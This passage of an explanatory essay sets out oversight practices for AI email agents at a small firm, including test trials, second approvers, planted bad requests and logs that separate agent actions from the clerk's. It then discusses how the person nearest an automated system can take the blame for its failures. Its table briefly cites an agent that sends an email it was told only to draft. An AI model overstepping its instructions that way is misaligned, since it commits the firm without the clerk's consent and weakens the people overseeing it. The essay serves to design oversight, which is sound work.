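- Run trials on test accounts before connecting real ones. The test mailbox should be about as full as the real one, since Summer Yue's agent had behaved well for weeks on a small inbox. The trial should also include vague requests and refusals, because an agent that handles clear instructions well may still guess badly.
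- Require a second approver for payments and for changes to bank details. A single misled person, or a single hacked account, then can't move money alone. The two people should check different things. If the clerk confirms that the firm owes the money, the other person can compare the account number with the firm's own supplier records. If both read the same summary from the agent, they are likely to miss the same error.
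- Give reviewers time and the power to refuse. The firm has to leave room in the clerk's day for checking replies against invoices, because deadlines lead to careless approvals. The clerk must also be able to say no without having to justify the delay to a manager who wants the inbox empty.
- Plant some bad requests. The owner could slip in a reply with the wrong amount or an unfamiliar account number and see whether the clerk refuses it, which an approval rate can't show. The software must block the planted item even if the clerk approves it. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans.
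- Review access whenever a vendor adds a feature. An annual review would have been too slow when Claude's Gmail connector learned to send. The owner should read the vendor's release notes and keep new tools switched off until someone has decided what rule applies to them.
- Keep logs that distinguish the agent from the user. The firm needs them to find out what happened, and the clerk needs them as protection. If every action appears under the clerk's name, the clerk can't prove that the agent made the promise.

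In a firm of three people, one person may have to do several of these jobs. The owner can keep the inventory and run the trials, but the second approver's role is the most important to keep separate. Nobody should approve a payment alone, even when the other approver is busy.

Staff may resent being tested with planted requests in secret, so the owner should tell them that tests will happen. Catching seven out of ten planted requests doesn't establish a clerk's reliable catch rate, so the owner should use the misses mainly to improve the approval screen or reduce the number of prompts. A clerk who expects misses to count against them has a reason to refuse every request that looks unfamiliar.

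### The reviewer who takes the blame

Critics object that putting a person in charge of approvals can protect the organisation more than anyone else. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, and that this protects the system and its makers.

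In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for switching off the car's built-in emergency braking and for failing to guard against inattention, which is a predictable result of watching a machine that rarely needs help.

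Ben Green makes a related argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them, and that the policies can make faulty systems look acceptable. Studies of how people judge agents' requests give the clerk's firm reason to take this seriously.

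The objection shows that being the last person to click is a poor test of who was at fault. The firm can ask instead who could have prevented the mistake. A reviewer is still useful, because a clerk who can see the invoice, has time to read it and can refuse will catch some errors that no software would.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The clerk approved a promise of €8,400 with the €840 invoice on the screen and time to read it | The clerk |
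| The clerk approved the same promise as one of 90 in an hour | The manager who set the workload |
| The agent sent an email that the clerk had told it only to draft | The owner who gave it permission to send |
| The approval prompt didn't show that the price agreements were attached | The vendor that designed the prompt, and the owner who chose the product |
| An update let the agent share folders, and nobody reviewed it | The owner |

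Blaming the clerk wouldn't free the firm from its promise to Northgate in any of these cases. It could also make the next incident worse, because a clerk who expects blame has good reason to keep quiet about a mistaken email, and the firm needs to know about the email before Northgate acts on it.
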